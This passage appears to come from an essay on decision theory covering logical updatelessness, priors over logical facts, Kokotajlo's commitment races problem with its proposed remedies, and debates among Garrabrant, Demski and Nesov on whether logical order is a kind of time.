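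An agent that keeps to such policies is logically updateless. A comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes such an agent as committing to a policy early in logical time whenever this raises expected utility, so that predictors with little computing power can know the policy. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent would commit to taking only box B before simulating anything, and the predictor would fill that box.

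To evaluate policies this way, the agent needs a prior over logical facts, and nobody has settled what that would be. Bloom and Demski point out in *Logical Uncertainty* that probability theory normally assumes a reasoner who knows everything that follows from her beliefs. Such a reasoner can't be certain of the axioms and still give an unknown digit a 50% chance of being odd, since the axioms already settle the digit. Logical induction allows such probabilities but revises them over time, so somebody has to decide which day's probabilities count as the prior. If the day is too early, the agent's policy will rest on crude beliefs, and if it is too late, she will already know the digit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 post, starts with the easy case, a "stupid" agent that can't calculate the digit and should agree to pay.

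In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Nesov suspected that a prior over statements was the wrong kind of object. A UDT agent learns from an ordinary observation where she is within a fixed collection of worlds, but a logical discovery can change her view of the collection itself, including what happens in its worlds and whether some belong there. He thought an agent should care about the worlds, and statements only describe them.

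The prior also has to cover how Omega chose its question. If Omega asks only about digits it knows to be even, an agent whose policy is to pay loses $100 every time. One commenter suggested letting a coin decide whether Omega rewards odd or even digits. That makes the offer fair, but it brings back an ordinary coin, which restores most of what made the original problem easier.

### Commitment races

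Early commitment protects an agent from being outguessed, but other agents can commit early too. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if she expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat herself unless she has a reputation to protect. The agent whose commitment the other learns about therefore has the advantage, as in Chicken, where the first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins.

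Here, "first" refers to the order in which an agent learns about the other, not to clock time. This order is specific to each agent, who gives way to whatever commitments she has learned about by the time she chooses. Thinking about the other agent is therefore risky, because she may discover a commitment that she then has to accommodate. In Slepnev's number game, an agent who writes 9 without looking does very well against one who looks before choosing. But if both write 9 without looking, their numbers add up to more than 10 and neither gets anything. More modest commitments, such as 6 and 5, can also exceed that limit.

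In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. They meet years later and end up at war, although each meant only to protect itself. Kokotajlo argues that the agents would be wiser if they waited, but that the race to commit first gives each of them a reason not to. This is his reply to the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the problem and make better commitments. People rarely get trapped this way, but unlike these agents, they can't rewrite themselves to make a threat irrevocable.

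One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay. Agents announce provisional commitments, and when the delay ends, each can confirm or withdraw its own depending on what the others do. This can start a new race over the final decisions, and everyone must accept the protocol beforehand. Another proposal is to treat one's decision procedure as a strategic choice and design it to reward others for visibly doing their part in a fair outcome. This gives others a reason to be fair and easy to read. But the agents still need compatible ideas of fairness, and they can only find out whether they have them by thinking about one another, which the race discourages.

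*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) made the bolder claim that an agent can easily resist such influence by committing before it simulates the other side. Within days, its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that the proposed method prevents disaster when both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly. This would help in the case of 6 and 5, but it assumes a small overlap. Work on the problem continues. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

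Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to avoid these traps. Kokotajlo is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. I think his doubt is reasonable, since all the remedies so far require the agents to agree on something before they have learned about each other.

### Whether the remaining order is a kind of time

Two FairBots don't fit neatly into a single order, because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Scott Garrabrant wants to rescue the concept of time from loops like this, and he thinks of time as causality. He calls agency a form of time travel because an agent chooses an act for its consequences, so in a sense the later event brings about the earlier one. In Newcomb's problem, someone simulating every atom would say that the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses, but the agent shouldn't decide as though her choice came too late to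 matter.

Garrabrant hopes to remove the loops by separating abstract versions of things from detailed ones. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the act would come first, then the filling of the box, and then the act in full physical detail. With the two FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation would come before either program's run.

Pearl's causal graphs make this hard to write down. The detailed version of an act determines its summary, so the natural arrow runs from detail to summary, but Garrabrant's examples need the summary to come first. Reversing the arrow doesn't fix this, because one can always add a second copy of the summary after the detailed act, and nothing in the graph explains why the two copies couldn't be swapped. Garrabrant presents this as an open problem.

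Demski partly escapes the loop by appealing to the limits of prediction. An early reasoner can predict a later one very accurately by studying similar agents, but any method short of running the whole computation might fail. The later agent's actual choice therefore always adds a little information.

Replying to Garrabrant, Nesov doubted that this order had much to do with time. He compared deciding to solving a set of constraints, where the solver considers facts in a sequence that often goes against chronological order and depends on the method used to find the solution. He thought a closer comparison was the order that computer scientists use for partial knowledge of what a program does. "It returns a number" comes before "it returns 1 or 2", which comes before "it returns 1". Each description adds detail about the same unchanged program. In May 2022 he added that he now took logical time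 more seriously, and that perhaps agents should reason in a way that respects such an order.
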